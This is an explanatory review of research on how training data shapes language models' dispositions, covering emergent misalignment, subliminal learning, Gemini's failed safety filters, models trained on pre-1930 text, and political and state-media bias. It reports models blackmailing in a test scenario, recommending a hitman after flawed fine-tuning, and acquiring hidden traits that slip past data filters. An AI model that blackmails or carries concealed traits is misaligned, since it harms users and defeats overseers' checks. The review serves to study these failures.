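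Li, Dai and colleagues therefore argue that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. When they told four models to be evil, without fine-tuning them, the average correlation with distance was only −0.08. But that average includes −0.66 for an Olmo model and +0.69 for a Gemma model, and the Olmo pattern was as strong as the one fine-tuning produced (−0.65). The persona account also doesn't require a persona to appear equally in every context.

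Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with a single evil persona. They took an Olmo model trained on insecure code and found the direction in its internal activity that separated misaligned answers from aligned ones. They then removed this direction from an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. The medical model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, when it should have fallen if both models had learned the same persona. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%.

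Distance helps to predict where the bad behaviour appears, but it doesn't explain why flawed code makes a model recommend a hitman. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* partly explains this. Its experiments show that a model can learn to behave badly only on the narrow task, but that behaving badly in general is a more stable and efficient solution, so training tends to produce it. Experts who answered a survey before seeing the results failed to predict the effect.

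Accidental features of the data can also mislead researchers about how lasting the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but that most of this apparent recovery was due to differences in answer length. When lengths were matched, the models could move back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour as the training data changed.

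### Traits hidden in number sequences

A developer who looked for flawed code could find and delete it. Subliminal learning is harder to prevent, because the student model picks up a trait from data in which a reader can find no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers give a teacher model a hidden instruction such as "You love owls." They then show it a few numbers and ask it to continue the sequence with up to ten more, each of at most three digits. They discard replies that contain anything except numbers in the requested format and fine-tune a student model on the rest, without the hidden instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

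Cloud and colleagues also found that misaligned behaviour can pass from teacher to student in this way. According to a Nature Asia press release, they acknowledge that the mechanism is unclear and that most of the traits they chose were simple, such as favourite animals and trees.

The effect is strongest when the teacher and student start from the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Cloud and colleagues proved a result that explains why, at least for very small changes. Suppose that acquiring the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount d from the shared starting point. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J records how much each weight affects the output. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJd, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap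 between this movement and the teacher's is

d · ηJᵀJd = η|Jd|²

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's change had no effect on that prompt. If d was itself a small training step toward loving owls, the student's step strengthens the same preference, even if the prompt was only about numbers.

An invented model with two weights, a and b, illustrates this. Its output on number prompts is a + b, and its preference for owls is b. Both weights start at 0. Owl training raises the teacher's b to 0.1, so its number output also rises to 0.1. Training a student to imitate this output raises both of its weights to 0.05, because both affect the output equally, and the student acquires half of the teacher's preference for owls. If a different student's number output is a − b, training it to produce 0.1 raises a to 0.05 and lowers b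 to −0.05, so its preference for owls falls. A student that starts from different weights than the teacher is in roughly this position.

The proof covers one small step, but fine-tuning takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the overlap is not guaranteed to stay positive as the student's weights change. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a teacher far from the shared starting point may be harder to follow, even though its outputs are more distinctive.

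The effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng, Springer and colleagues trained a student on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. When they trained all of the student's weights, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When they froze those weights and trained only a very small add-on, called a low-rank adapter, it did so 87% of the time. Both figures are for the learning rate that gave the strongest effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no effect in three models when all the weights were trained.

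The comparison is surprising because developers often use adapters and similar restrictions to stop fine-tuning from changing a model too much. Feng, Springer and colleagues suggest that restricted training favours simple solutions, and that "love cats" may be a simpler way to fit thousands of slightly unusual number sequences than memorising each one. Using more data had the same effect as tightening the restriction, but repeating a small data set did not.

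### Selecting data without writing any

Subliminal learning usually needs a teacher to write new data. In logit-linear selection, a method Aden-Ali and colleagues developed, the teacher only chooses among existing examples. Each example has a prompt p, a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻. If s is an instruction describing the trait, the example's score is

w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

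where π is the probability the teacher assigns to an answer. The score is high if the instruction makes the teacher lean further toward the preferred answer. Training a student on the highest-scoring examples can give it the trait, although none of the text was written to express it. This is a pure selection effect. A reviewer could approve every example and still miss the bias, because it comes from which examples are absent.

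A third method, phantom transfer, is closer to how companies build fine-tuning sets. A teacher model with a hidden preference, for example for the United Kingdom, answers ordinary requests. Rules and a model that is told the preference then remove any answer that seems to hint at it. The student still picks up the preference, even when it is built on a different model from the teacher. Feng, Springer and colleagues report that later investigators found faint traces of the preference in the filtered answers, which people and models could often identify. The filter may therefore have missed visible evidence, a more ordinary failure than the one in the number experiments.

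In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) developed a way to find such traits before training. They searched for the instruction that would make a model most likely to produce a given data set. In theory, the teacher's real instruction fits best, because any other instruction predicts slightly different probabilities. In 18 of 20 searches on number sequences, the resulting instruction named the right animal. One began by describing an assistant "with a profound love for cats".

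The method also found the trait in some data sets that didn't pass it to a student, so a failed transfer doesn't show that the data are free of it. But the tests mostly used teachers with a short hidden instruction about one animal. A trait that a teacher acquired over months of training might be much harder to put into words.

### Failed filters at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, an informal research update posted in June 2026, examines the same problem in a commercial model. The team had found that deleting examples of unwanted behaviour from fine-tuning data often works poorly, and it wanted to know why. The post reports preliminary results on three traits that Gemini models have after fine-tuning: negative emotion, which the team measured by repeatedly telling the model it was wrong; date confusion, in which the model doubts that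 the year is 2026; and blackmail in a version of the contrived office scenario that Anthropic used.

The researchers took the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash and 10,000 prompts from the fine-tuning set of Olmo 3, a model that does not show these traits. They fine-tuned one copy on answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro and another on Olmo's original answers, which came from two other companies' models. They fine-tuned more copies on answers by the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Date confusion and blackmail persisted in the copy trained on Gemini's answers but not in the one trained on Olmo's, and copies generally scored higher when the model that wrote their answers did. Negative emotion declined when the prompts changed, largely regardless of which model answered them.

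The team then looked for the prompts responsible. It picked out the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date for date confusion, and the 540 where an answer involved role-play for blackmail. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the trait, even though Gemini had written all the other answers. Using Gemini's answers for only these prompts produced the trait. But dropping the prompts had almost no effect.

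The size of the change can't explain this. Swapping the answers that mention dates affects 7% of the data, and random swaps reduced date confusion only in proportion to the number of answers swapped. The Olmo answers must have had an effect that deletion could not, probably by showing the student how an assistant without the trait handles a document dated 2026. After deletion, the data contained little on that subject, and the student had to extrapolate from 9,266 other answers by a model that has the trait.

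The team started with seven possible reasons why filters fail. The table shows how the results for date confusion and blackmail bear on each reason.

| Possible reason | Bearing of the results |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait escape the filter | Consistent |
| The student infers a persona from all the answers together | Consistent |
| Fine-tuning selects a Gemini persona learned in pretraining | Against the simplest version, since the three traits behaved differently |
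| Subliminal learning | Against, since teacher and student started from different weights |
| The prompts leave the behaviour open, so the model falls back on pretraining | Against, since the same prompts gave different results with different answers |
| Some prompts cause the trait whatever the answers | Against, for the same reason |
| Pretraining fixed the trait | Against, since other models' answers removed it |

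The evidence against subliminal learning is weaker than it appears in the table. Shared starting weights matter most for narrow data such as number sequences, and in phantom transfer a preference can pass between different models through varied, ordinary answers. If faint visible traces in those answers carry the preference, the effect is hard to distinguish from mild examples escaping a filter.

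The first two reasons are difficult to separate, and Google DeepMind doesn't claim to have done so. The team thinks Gemini blackmails in this test because it readily plays roles. That readiness could show up faintly in many answers that a filter for blackmail would miss, and those answers could be described either as mild examples or as evidence of a persona. Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts, from a set about harmful requests, also raised the blackmail rate when Olmo's answers made up the rest of the training data. The trait seems to have several sources, any of which may be enough to produce it.

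Olmo itself hardly ever noticed the opportunity to blackmail anyone, so its good score may reflect a lack of ability. That explanation applies less to the Gemini student trained on Olmo's answers, which noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students did and was the least likely to take it when it noticed.

### Whether models return to their pretrained behaviour

Later fine-tuning may undo even a successful change. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji and colleagues propose that models are elastic, meaning that they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They treat training as data compression and argue that, because the pretraining corpus is vastly larger than any alignment set, a model that has to fit both should lose its fit to the alignment set first.

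To test this, they took an earlier and a later copy of a model from its alignment training, each with its own data set. In forward alignment, the earlier copy trains on the later copy's data, and in inverse alignment, the later copy trains on the earlier copy's data. Inverse alignment had a lower training loss with every model and data set they tried. They interpret this as showing that going back is easier than going forward.

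However, the two losses come from different data, so a lower loss could mean only that the earlier copy's data were easier to predict. Loss also doesn't measure how often a model refuses a dangerous request or insults someone.

Their second prediction, called rebound, concerns behaviour more directly. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises the finding that models trained on more examples of good behaviour did better at first but deteriorated faster when fine-tuned on bad examples. This may be partly because they had further to fall. A drop from 95% good answers to 60% is steeper than one from 75% to 60%. Elasticity would make the stronger prediction that the models keep moving toward the base model's behaviour, not just toward the bad examples.

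Elasticity alone doesn't explain emergent misalignment, even though a few thousand examples undo much of the safety training. A base model can continue a text in many voices, most of them harmless, so a return to its pretraining behavior wouldn't by itself produce an assistant that praises Nazis. Later training also doesn't always undo earlier training. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, the effects of added documents about AI survived further training on harmless tasks. How quickly a disposition fades probably depends on whether the new data conflict with it and on the size of the original corpus.

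### Why deleting examples may leave the trait

Deletion works best when the deleted text is the only source of what a developer wants to remove. A model can't easily reconstruct laboratory procedures from unrelated documents, so filtering out text about biological threats kept O'Brien and colleagues' models from learning about them. But a disposition such as a readiness to deceive can have many sources, including answers that no reviewer would flag. Removing the obvious examples leaves those other sources in place, and the model gets no guidance for the situations the examples covered. Broader deletion leaves fewer sources, which may be why removing nearly all text about AI reduced misaligned choices in Tice and colleagues' models.

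A developer who finds no remaining examples of a trait in the data still has to test the trained model for it. If the model has the trait, replacing the relevant answers with answers from a model that lacks it seems more promising than deleting them, though the direct evidence comes from two traits in one informal study. Replacement also requires knowing which answers to replace. Number sequences contain no suspicious answers, so it is safer to use a teacher that lacks the trait or has a different base model from the student's.

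## Models trained only on text from the past

Several teams have trained language models from scratch on text published before a chosen year. They try to exclude everything written later, though some usually gets in. Almost all the writers in these corpora are therefore people who could get published at the time and whose work a library later kept and scanned. A 1913 cutoff, if it works, removes everything that women, minorities and colonised peoples have published since, whereas the filters discussed earlier remove only part of the text by or about a group.

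*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presented the largest of these models, Talkie-1930, in April 2026. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) lists its sources as books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law, all old enough to be out of copyright in the United States. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, whose training text stops just before the First World War. A University of Zurich team built Ranke-4B in 2025. It has five versions, which daily.dev, a news site for programmers, lists by cutoff date. Kocur trained three small models on Polish text (*Wieszcz-XIX*, 2026), and Liu trained one on Classical Chinese (*Lüshi-1840*, 2026).

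| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 47, 107 and 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens | 1918 |
| Lüshi-1840 | 983 million | 1.28 billion characters | 1840 |

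The cutoff is the latest date allowed in a corpus, so some of the text is older, as Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026) points out about Talkie. TypewriterLM's text begins in 1700, so its answer to a question about marriage could draw on two centuries of opinion.

These corpora also draw on a narrow range of sources. Harvard's library supplied 97.7% of TypewriterLM's text, and one library in Kraków supplied 79% of Kocur's. Poland was then divided among three empires. According to the catalogue records, 62% of Kocur's scanned documents came from Austria-Hungary, 23% from the Russian Empire and 6% from the German Empire, and nearly all the documents were issues of periodicals. His models therefore reflect the press of Kraków and Lwów more than Polish opinion in general.

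### Sample answers and a small screen

Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM's knowledge and its ability to follow instructions, but not its attitudes toward social groups. They warn that it may write things people now find offensive.

Boing Boing reprints an answer from Talkie about how a gentleman should call on a lady. He should leave one card, keep the visit short, and come no more than once a fortnight in winter and once a month in summer. The developers fine-tuned the chat version on material from etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals and encyclopedias, according to their page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. The answer may therefore be close to a passage in one of those manuals, although it sounds like a period view of women, and it doesn't show how the model would describe, for example, a woman who owned a factory.

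Kocur reports both sample outputs and a measurement. He got the samples by prompting two of his models with "The Jewish question in Galicia", a newspaper phrase of the period. The 107-million-parameter model produced hostile, stereotyped text that blamed Jewish innkeepers for drunkenness and declared Jews unfit for public office. The 349-million-parameter model imitated a demographic report, with invented figures that contradicted one another. The prompt already presents Jews as a problem to discuss, so these samples show that the models can produce antisemitic text but not how often they do.

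To estimate how often the largest model writes prejudiced text after a neutral opening, Kocur had it write 2,577 continuations of such openings, taken from documents that name no national, ethnic or religious group. The model named such a group in 320 continuations, or 12.4%. He read 32 of the 320 in random order and judged three of them prejudiced. At that rate, about 1.2% of all the continuations would be prejudiced, but with only three cases the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.4% to 3%. Checking only continuations that name a group would also miss contempt for women, or for colonial subjects whom the text doesn't name as a group.

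Kocur had five current language models apply the same written definition of prejudice to the 301 continuations that an earlier version of his word list had flagged. The share they judged prejudiced ranged from 6.3% to 39.9%, so a study that used only one of these models as its judge could have reported almost any rate in that range. On the 27 texts that both he and the models read, their agreement with him ranged from barely better than chance to moderate.

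Neither Luo and colleagues nor Kocur measured attitudes toward women, empire or religious belief. Kocur writes that Polish print of the period contains a great deal of misogynist and colonial writing, so his models probably learned some of it.

### Novels from seven decades

Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) studied attitudes by period more systematically in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*. They collected 593 bestselling novels from 1950 to 2019, a corpus they call BookPAGE, and fine-tuned three modern models on each decade's novels separately. Each fine-tuned model completed sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is" 50 times each, and GPT-4 classified the person in each answer. In a check of 50 answers, GPT-4 classified 46 correctly.

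The prompts covered gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, with five or six roles for each. The table shows some results for Llama 3, the largest of the three models. Many answers named no gender, race or religion, so the percentages don't add up to 100.

| Decade | Novels | CEO is a woman | CEO is a man | Woman's partner is a woman | Mathematician is Black | Mathematician is white | Person defacing a monument is Muslim |
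|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 64 | 8% | 60% | 2% | 28% | 20% | 22% |
| 1960s | 76 | 4% | 50% | 0% | 26% | 20% | 34% |
| 1970s | 89 | 8% | 62% | 0% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| 1980s | 96 | 4% | 62% | 0% | 22% | 12% | 36% |
| 1990s | 97 | 12% | 36% | 6% | 28% | 20% | 26% |
| 2000s | 92 | 12% | 36% | 10% | 14% | 18% | 38% |
| 2010s | 79 | 22% | 42% | 12% | 6% | 10% | 48% |

The rise in women chief executives from 8% to 22% is only from four answers to eleven, which chance could explain. Combining the decades gives more convincing evidence, with women making up 6% of the answers from the first four models and 15% of those from the last three.

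Madhusudan and colleagues link the increase in answers with Muslim vandals, from 13 for the 1990s to 19 for the 2000s, to the attacks of September 2001. But the increase is small, and the figure for the 1980s was already close to that for the 2000s. The fall in answers with Black mathematicians is too large to be chance, but answers with white mathematicians also became rarer, so part of the fall comes from answers that no longer mentioned race.

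Only 64 to 97 novels represent each decade, so a handful of thrillers about terrorism could change the models' answers about religion. Most of the novelists were white, and men outnumbered women. Fine-tuning separate models on two random halves of each decade's novels would show how much the results depend on particular books.

These models were trained on modern web text before they were trained on the novels. Madhusudan and colleagues argue that the novels were the main influence, because three different models gave similar answers after training on the same books. For example, each named a woman as the nurse about 70% of the time. But models trained on similar web pages might agree about nurses anyway. Comparing one model's versions for different decades gives better evidence, because all seven had the same earlier training.

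They also report that the model fine-tuned on the 1950s novels made the CEO a man in 60% of its answers, even though the role of CEO never occurs in those novels. The model may have generalised from the novels' other bosses, or kept an association from its original training.

### Later text in old corpora

A model trained from scratch on old text avoids the second possibility only if the text really is old. Most developers select documents by the date in a library catalogue, but that date often doesn't apply to the text.

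TypewriterLM had a training cutoff of 1913, but its output correctly gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic, and an early version generated text about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to periodicals catalogued under the date of their first issue. For example, the journal of the House of Representatives began in 1789, so volumes from the civil rights era passed the date filter. Luo and colleagues also report that Talkie, which had a cutoff of 1930, correctly identified who was US president in 1936.

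To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked the models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. One chat version of TypewriterLM gave correct details beyond those in the question for 20.3% of events before its cutoff and 0.6% of events after it. If it recalls leaked events as often as earlier ones, its corpus covers about 3% of later events. The true share could be higher, because leaked events probably appear in fewer documents, or lower, because some correct details may be lucky guesses.

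Kocur searched his corpus for words and dates that should not occur in it. Before cleaning, 331 documents contained "hitler". But a simple search for late dates also produces false positives, such as a 1908 loan that ran until 1968, or an encyclopedia in which the scanning software had misread 1289 as 1989. He removed 2.5% of the text and estimates that between 0.04% and 0.38% of the remaining corpus is still too recent, including 1930s translations of Proust.

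Liu had a harder problem, because the open collections of old Chinese books give no publication dates. He first assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines, which put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. When he prompted the resulting model with a list of emperors' reign names up to the one current in 1840, it continued with the next. He then had a language model date the books from their titles and opening lines, and wrote rules to delete late passages. A search for signs of modern text that the rules didn't cover still found at least four books apparently written after 1840.

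A fraction of a percent of stray text, spread over many subjects, probably does little to a model's attitudes, but text concentrated on one subject could matter more. Tice and colleagues changed their models' predictions about how AI behaves with documents that made up about 1% of the tokens. Congressional records on civil rights are directly relevant to how a model from "1913" would discuss race. An opinion that is fifty years too modern is harder to spot in an answer than a wrong date, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that later social values could have entered their corpus unnoticed.

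### Modern values in chat training

Modern views can also enter when developers turn a base model into a chatbot, because the example answers used for training usually come from modern people or models. Talkie's developers took their examples from old reference works, but then trained the chat version on the preferences of a language model judge. If the judge gives low scores to answers that are offensive by modern standards, Talkie will learn to avoid them, and a user might overestimate how tolerant writers before 1931 were.

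Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by restricting the words in TypewriterLM's example answers. They built each answer from a passage p published before 1913. If V(p) is the set of words in the passage and A is a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "thou", every word in the answer must belong to

V(p) ∪ A

A program rejects any answer that breaks this rule, but allows small changes such as different word endings and corrected scanning errors. Numbers must also come from the passage. An answer based on a sermon about marriage therefore can't contain "gender roles" unless the preacher used those words.

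The rule controls vocabulary better than it controls opinion. Someone could turn a passage stating that "the natives are unfit to govern" into "the natives are fit to govern" or "the natives are not unfit to govern" using almost only the passage's own words. Modern influence can also come from the questions. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, though people checked them. After training on that set, TypewriterLM's own base model wrote the questions for the larger set of 287,860 pairs.

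Modern language models also selected which pairs to keep, by ranking the first set and screening the second. This selection could pass on a modern model's preferences even if every answer is authentic, as happened when Aden-Ali and colleagues had a teacher model choose among existing examples. If the model tended to reject answers that praised conquest, the remaining answers would praise it less than the books do.

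Researchers who want to measure attitudes can avoid this problem by testing base models, as Kocur did. Talkie's developers have released a modern model with the same design, trained with the same amount of computing. Comparing the two base versions on the same prompts would show how much the corpus changes their attitudes. It wouldn't show which difference between the corpora was responsible, since web pages differ from old books in style and subject as well as date.

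### An era or its printed record

In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can write as someone in a particular historical setting would have. Their benchmark has 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a setting, because people of the period disagreed with one another. In one, the model has to describe the British politician Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education in India as an Indian nationalist historian would have in 1922. The historian gave the credit to Indians, who had founded a college before Macaulay wrote about the subject. One of the wrong answers comes from a colonial government report that credits Macaulay. Both views were in print by 1922, so a model cannot represent the period by adopting a single attitude toward empire.

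The first part of the benchmark measures whether a model gives the authentic answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. On questions that ask for a passage in a given setting, Talkie's base model chose correctly 24.9% of the time and its modern twin 13.6%. On questions that ask for missing text, they scored 39.5% and 18.2%. The old corpus clearly helped, but some of the wrong answers are recognizable by their modern wording, so part of Talkie's lead may come from knowing how people wrote rather than what they thought.

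In the second part, models write their own answers. A language model compares these with authentic answers and with wrong ones of varying quality, on a scale where authentic answers average 90. Talkie's chat version scored 32.9 for passages in a given setting, ahead of GPT-4o at 26.0 but far behind GPT-5.6 at 71.7. It scored only 6.3 for missing text, compared with 91.0 for GPT-5.6, which suggests that it often couldn't handle the task. Its low scores are therefore weak evidence about its outlook. The modern models probably didn't succeed by memorising answers, since four modern models failed all 240 attempts to recall obscure names from the source texts.

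A program that estimates when text was written also judged Talkie's prose to be about 13 years too recent on average. Talkie's corpus probably contains more text from later decades, and its training didn't require it to distinguish between decades. GPT-6 Astra's prose was only four years off. But Underwood and colleagues find that modern models exaggerate whatever is foreign to present-day readers, using too many "thees" and "thous" and making women too pious. A student who asked such a model what Victorian women believed could get an exaggerated answer in a convincing period style.

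A perfect score would still show only that a model can write like people who published. Underwood and colleagues deliberately sought less common voices, including women, a formerly enslaved man, and authors published in Bombay, Madras and Tokyo, but they acknowledge that published writing mostly records the experience of elites. They add that a model meant to represent people picked at random from the streets of 1850 would need a different test, which would be very hard to build. Reweighting the corpus toward rarer authors would help only with people who left writing behind. If a mill worker's opinions were never written down, a model can only infer them from what others wrote about mill workers.

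## From corpora to deployed chatbots: correlations and audits

The companies behind commercial chatbots keep their training corpora secret, so outsiders can't retrain a chatbot without one kind of text and see what changes. Some researchers instead study open models, whose corpora anyone can read, and check whether a model's opinions match those in its training text. Others question commercial chatbots and infer from the answers what the models were probably trained on.

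### Political leaning in open data sets

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) estimated how much left-leaning and right-leaning text is in the training data of Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters), Falcon2 (11 billion) and Pythia (12 billion). They chose these three open models because their pretraining corpora overlap very little. For Olmo 3, they also examined the midtraining documents, the fine-tuning examples and the preference data.

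The study used between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each data set, leaving out code and mathematics. Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The models were instructed to look for partisan wording (such as "estate tax" on the left and "death tax" on the right), agreement with American parties' positions, and one-sided coverage.

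| Data set | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
| Olmo 3 preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

The post-training sets had less political text than the others, but what they had was more one-sided.

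On 2,923 human-labelled news articles, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true ratios could be higher than those in the table. It also gave 14% of the neutral articles a political label. Most web pages are easier to recognise as neutral than news articles are, but because about 94% of the Olmo 3 pretraining sample was neutral, mislabelling just 2% of neutral pages would account for almost a third of the political documents the classifier found. A second check couldn't detect this error because it used only left-leaning and right-leaning documents from an Olmo corpus.

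The figures describe finished data sets, not the web before filtering, so they don't show whether selection caused the skew. It may instead reflect what people publish. The labelled news articles came from the 94 most visited American news outlets of 2019. Of these articles, 1,148 leaned left and 627 leaned right, a left-to-right ratio of 1.83, which is close to the 1.77 in Olmo 3's pretraining data.

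### Comparing the data with the models

To compare data with models, Ceron and colleagues scored both on eight policies, including a larger welfare state, stricter migration rules and more environmental protection. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each document supported or opposed each policy. If s documents support a policy and o oppose it, the data set's stance is

(s − o) / (s + o)

which runs from −1 to 1. For the models, the researchers used 239 statements from voting advice tools in seven European countries, such as one about free childcare for at least three days a week. Each model answered every statement 2,160 times, across six wordings and twelve versions of the instructions. A model that always takes the same side scores near 1 or −1, and a model that wavers scores near 0.

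They then calculated the correlation between a model's eight scores and those of its training data.

| Model | Data set | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Pretraining | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 base | Midtraining | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3 after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after preference training | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
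| Olmo 3, final version | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon2 | Pretraining | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | Pretraining | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average correlation is 0.88, but five of the seven correlations come from versions of one model, and each is based on only eight data points. The result for Pythia is not statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to its many invalid answers.

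Ceron and colleagues say that the correlation doesn't establish cause. One reason is that the corpora resemble one another. The stances of the four pretraining and midtraining sets correlate with each other at 0.96 on average. If Olmo 3's base model correlates at 0.92 with its own corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with another, then the model's correlation with the other corpus must be at least

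0.92 × 0.96 − √((1 − 0.92²)(1 − 0.96²)) = 0.77

even if the model never trained on it. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that a model follows its own data rather than opinions that are common in English text generally. Stronger evidence would come from corpora that disagree about several policies and models that disagree in the same way.

A correlation also doesn't show whether a model exaggerates the stances in its corpus. If a corpus has stances of 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1 on three policies and a model has 0.4, 0.8 and −0.4, the correlation is 1, although the model's stances are four times as strong.

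In Olmo 3, the match seems to exist before post-training and barely improve afterwards. Ceron and colleagues conclude that pretraining establishes it. The base model already leaned the same way as the finished one on each policy, which counts against the idea that post-training alone creates the political lean. But all the data sets lean the same way too, so the comparison can't show how much each stage contributes. The intervals are also so wide that the rise from 0.91 to 0.96 may be due to chance. Other language models wrote many of the fine-tuning answers, so the 0.96 may partly measure how similar one model's opinions are to another's.

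The fine-tuning data had a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining and midtraining data on five of the eight policies, and the preference data did on three. One of those three was law and order, on which all the other data sets had only a weak stance. The models trained on the preference data still had hardly any stance on it, which is slight evidence against the idea that models follow their data closely. However, preference training also teaches a model to avoid the rejected answer in each pair, so counting the opinions in the text may be a poor guide to what the model learns.

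Experiments that continue a model's pretraining on partisan text are better evidence of cause. Feng, Park and colleagues ran such experiments and found mostly small shifts.

### Chinese state media in training data

Waight and colleagues studied a narrower kind of text, which they call state-coordinated media, and tried to trace its influence from the corpus to the chatbot. They represented it with 530,694 newspaper articles that follow scripts from the Chinese government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Their argument combines six studies that provide different kinds of evidence.

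| Study | What the researchers did | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched an open corpus for state-coordinated text | Descriptive |
| 2 | Had commercial models complete official phrases | Indirect sign of exposure |
| 3 | Trained an open model further on state-coordinated text | Causal, for that model |
| 4 | Asked commercial models questions in Chinese and English | Causal for the language, correlational for state media |
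| 5 | Repeated study 4 with real users' questions | As for study 4 |
| 6 | Compared answers about 37 countries with their press freedom | Correlational |

In the first study, they searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a cleaned collection of web text drawn from Common Crawl. They compared documents by their shared five-word sequences and counted a match when the cosine similarity was at least 0.2. If two documents are the same length and neither repeats a sequence, a similarity of 0.2 means they share a fifth of their sequences. Two research assistants checked pairs just above the cutoff and judged that 86% and 95% of them, respectively, involved copying, either from each other or from a common source.

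About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, matched official text. The rate ranged from 3% to 24% for documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, but was close to the overall rate for documents about football or the weather. When the researchers searched for copied Chinese Wikipedia text in the same way, they found that official text was 12 times as common. They also report that matches were 41 times as numerous as pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own site, but that comparison is a little unfair because it counts copies of official text anywhere on the web and Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia.

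Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. A developer who blocked those sites would still keep most of the official text, because other sites had copied it.

CulturaX is open, but nobody outside the companies knows how similar it is to the data behind ChatGPT or Claude. In the second study, the researchers looked for traces of official text in the commercial models. They picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguish state-coordinated text from the rest of CulturaX, gave five models the first ten words of each phrase, and compared the continuation with the real ending. The models reproduced between 3% and almost 10% of the endings, at least as often as they completed common phrases from ordinary Chinese web text.

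The researchers accepted endings with small differences, and hand labelling supported their cutoff. Official phrases are formulaic, so a model might guess an ending it had never read, but Waight and colleagues estimate that the official phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones. The models had therefore probably trained on this wording, though the result doesn't show that this training changed their opinions.

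### Further training on scripted news

The third study is the only one that varied the training text. Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on one of three sets of Chinese documents. The first was scripted news. The second was unscripted news from the same state-controlled press, matched to the first by topic, year and length. The third was ordinary web text from CulturaX. They then gave every version the same English fine-tuning and used GPT-4o to compare its answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 that had only the fine-tuning.

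After 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model gave the answer more favourable to China's government almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but by less. After 64,000 documents, the three models gave different answers to "Is China an autocracy?" The model trained on web text said yes. The one trained on unscripted news said no and described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news said that China was a democracy.

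The two kinds of news covered similar subjects, so the difference between them must come from something else about the scripted articles, such as their slant or repeated phrases. The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean, which both share some tokens with Chinese. It also appeared in English.

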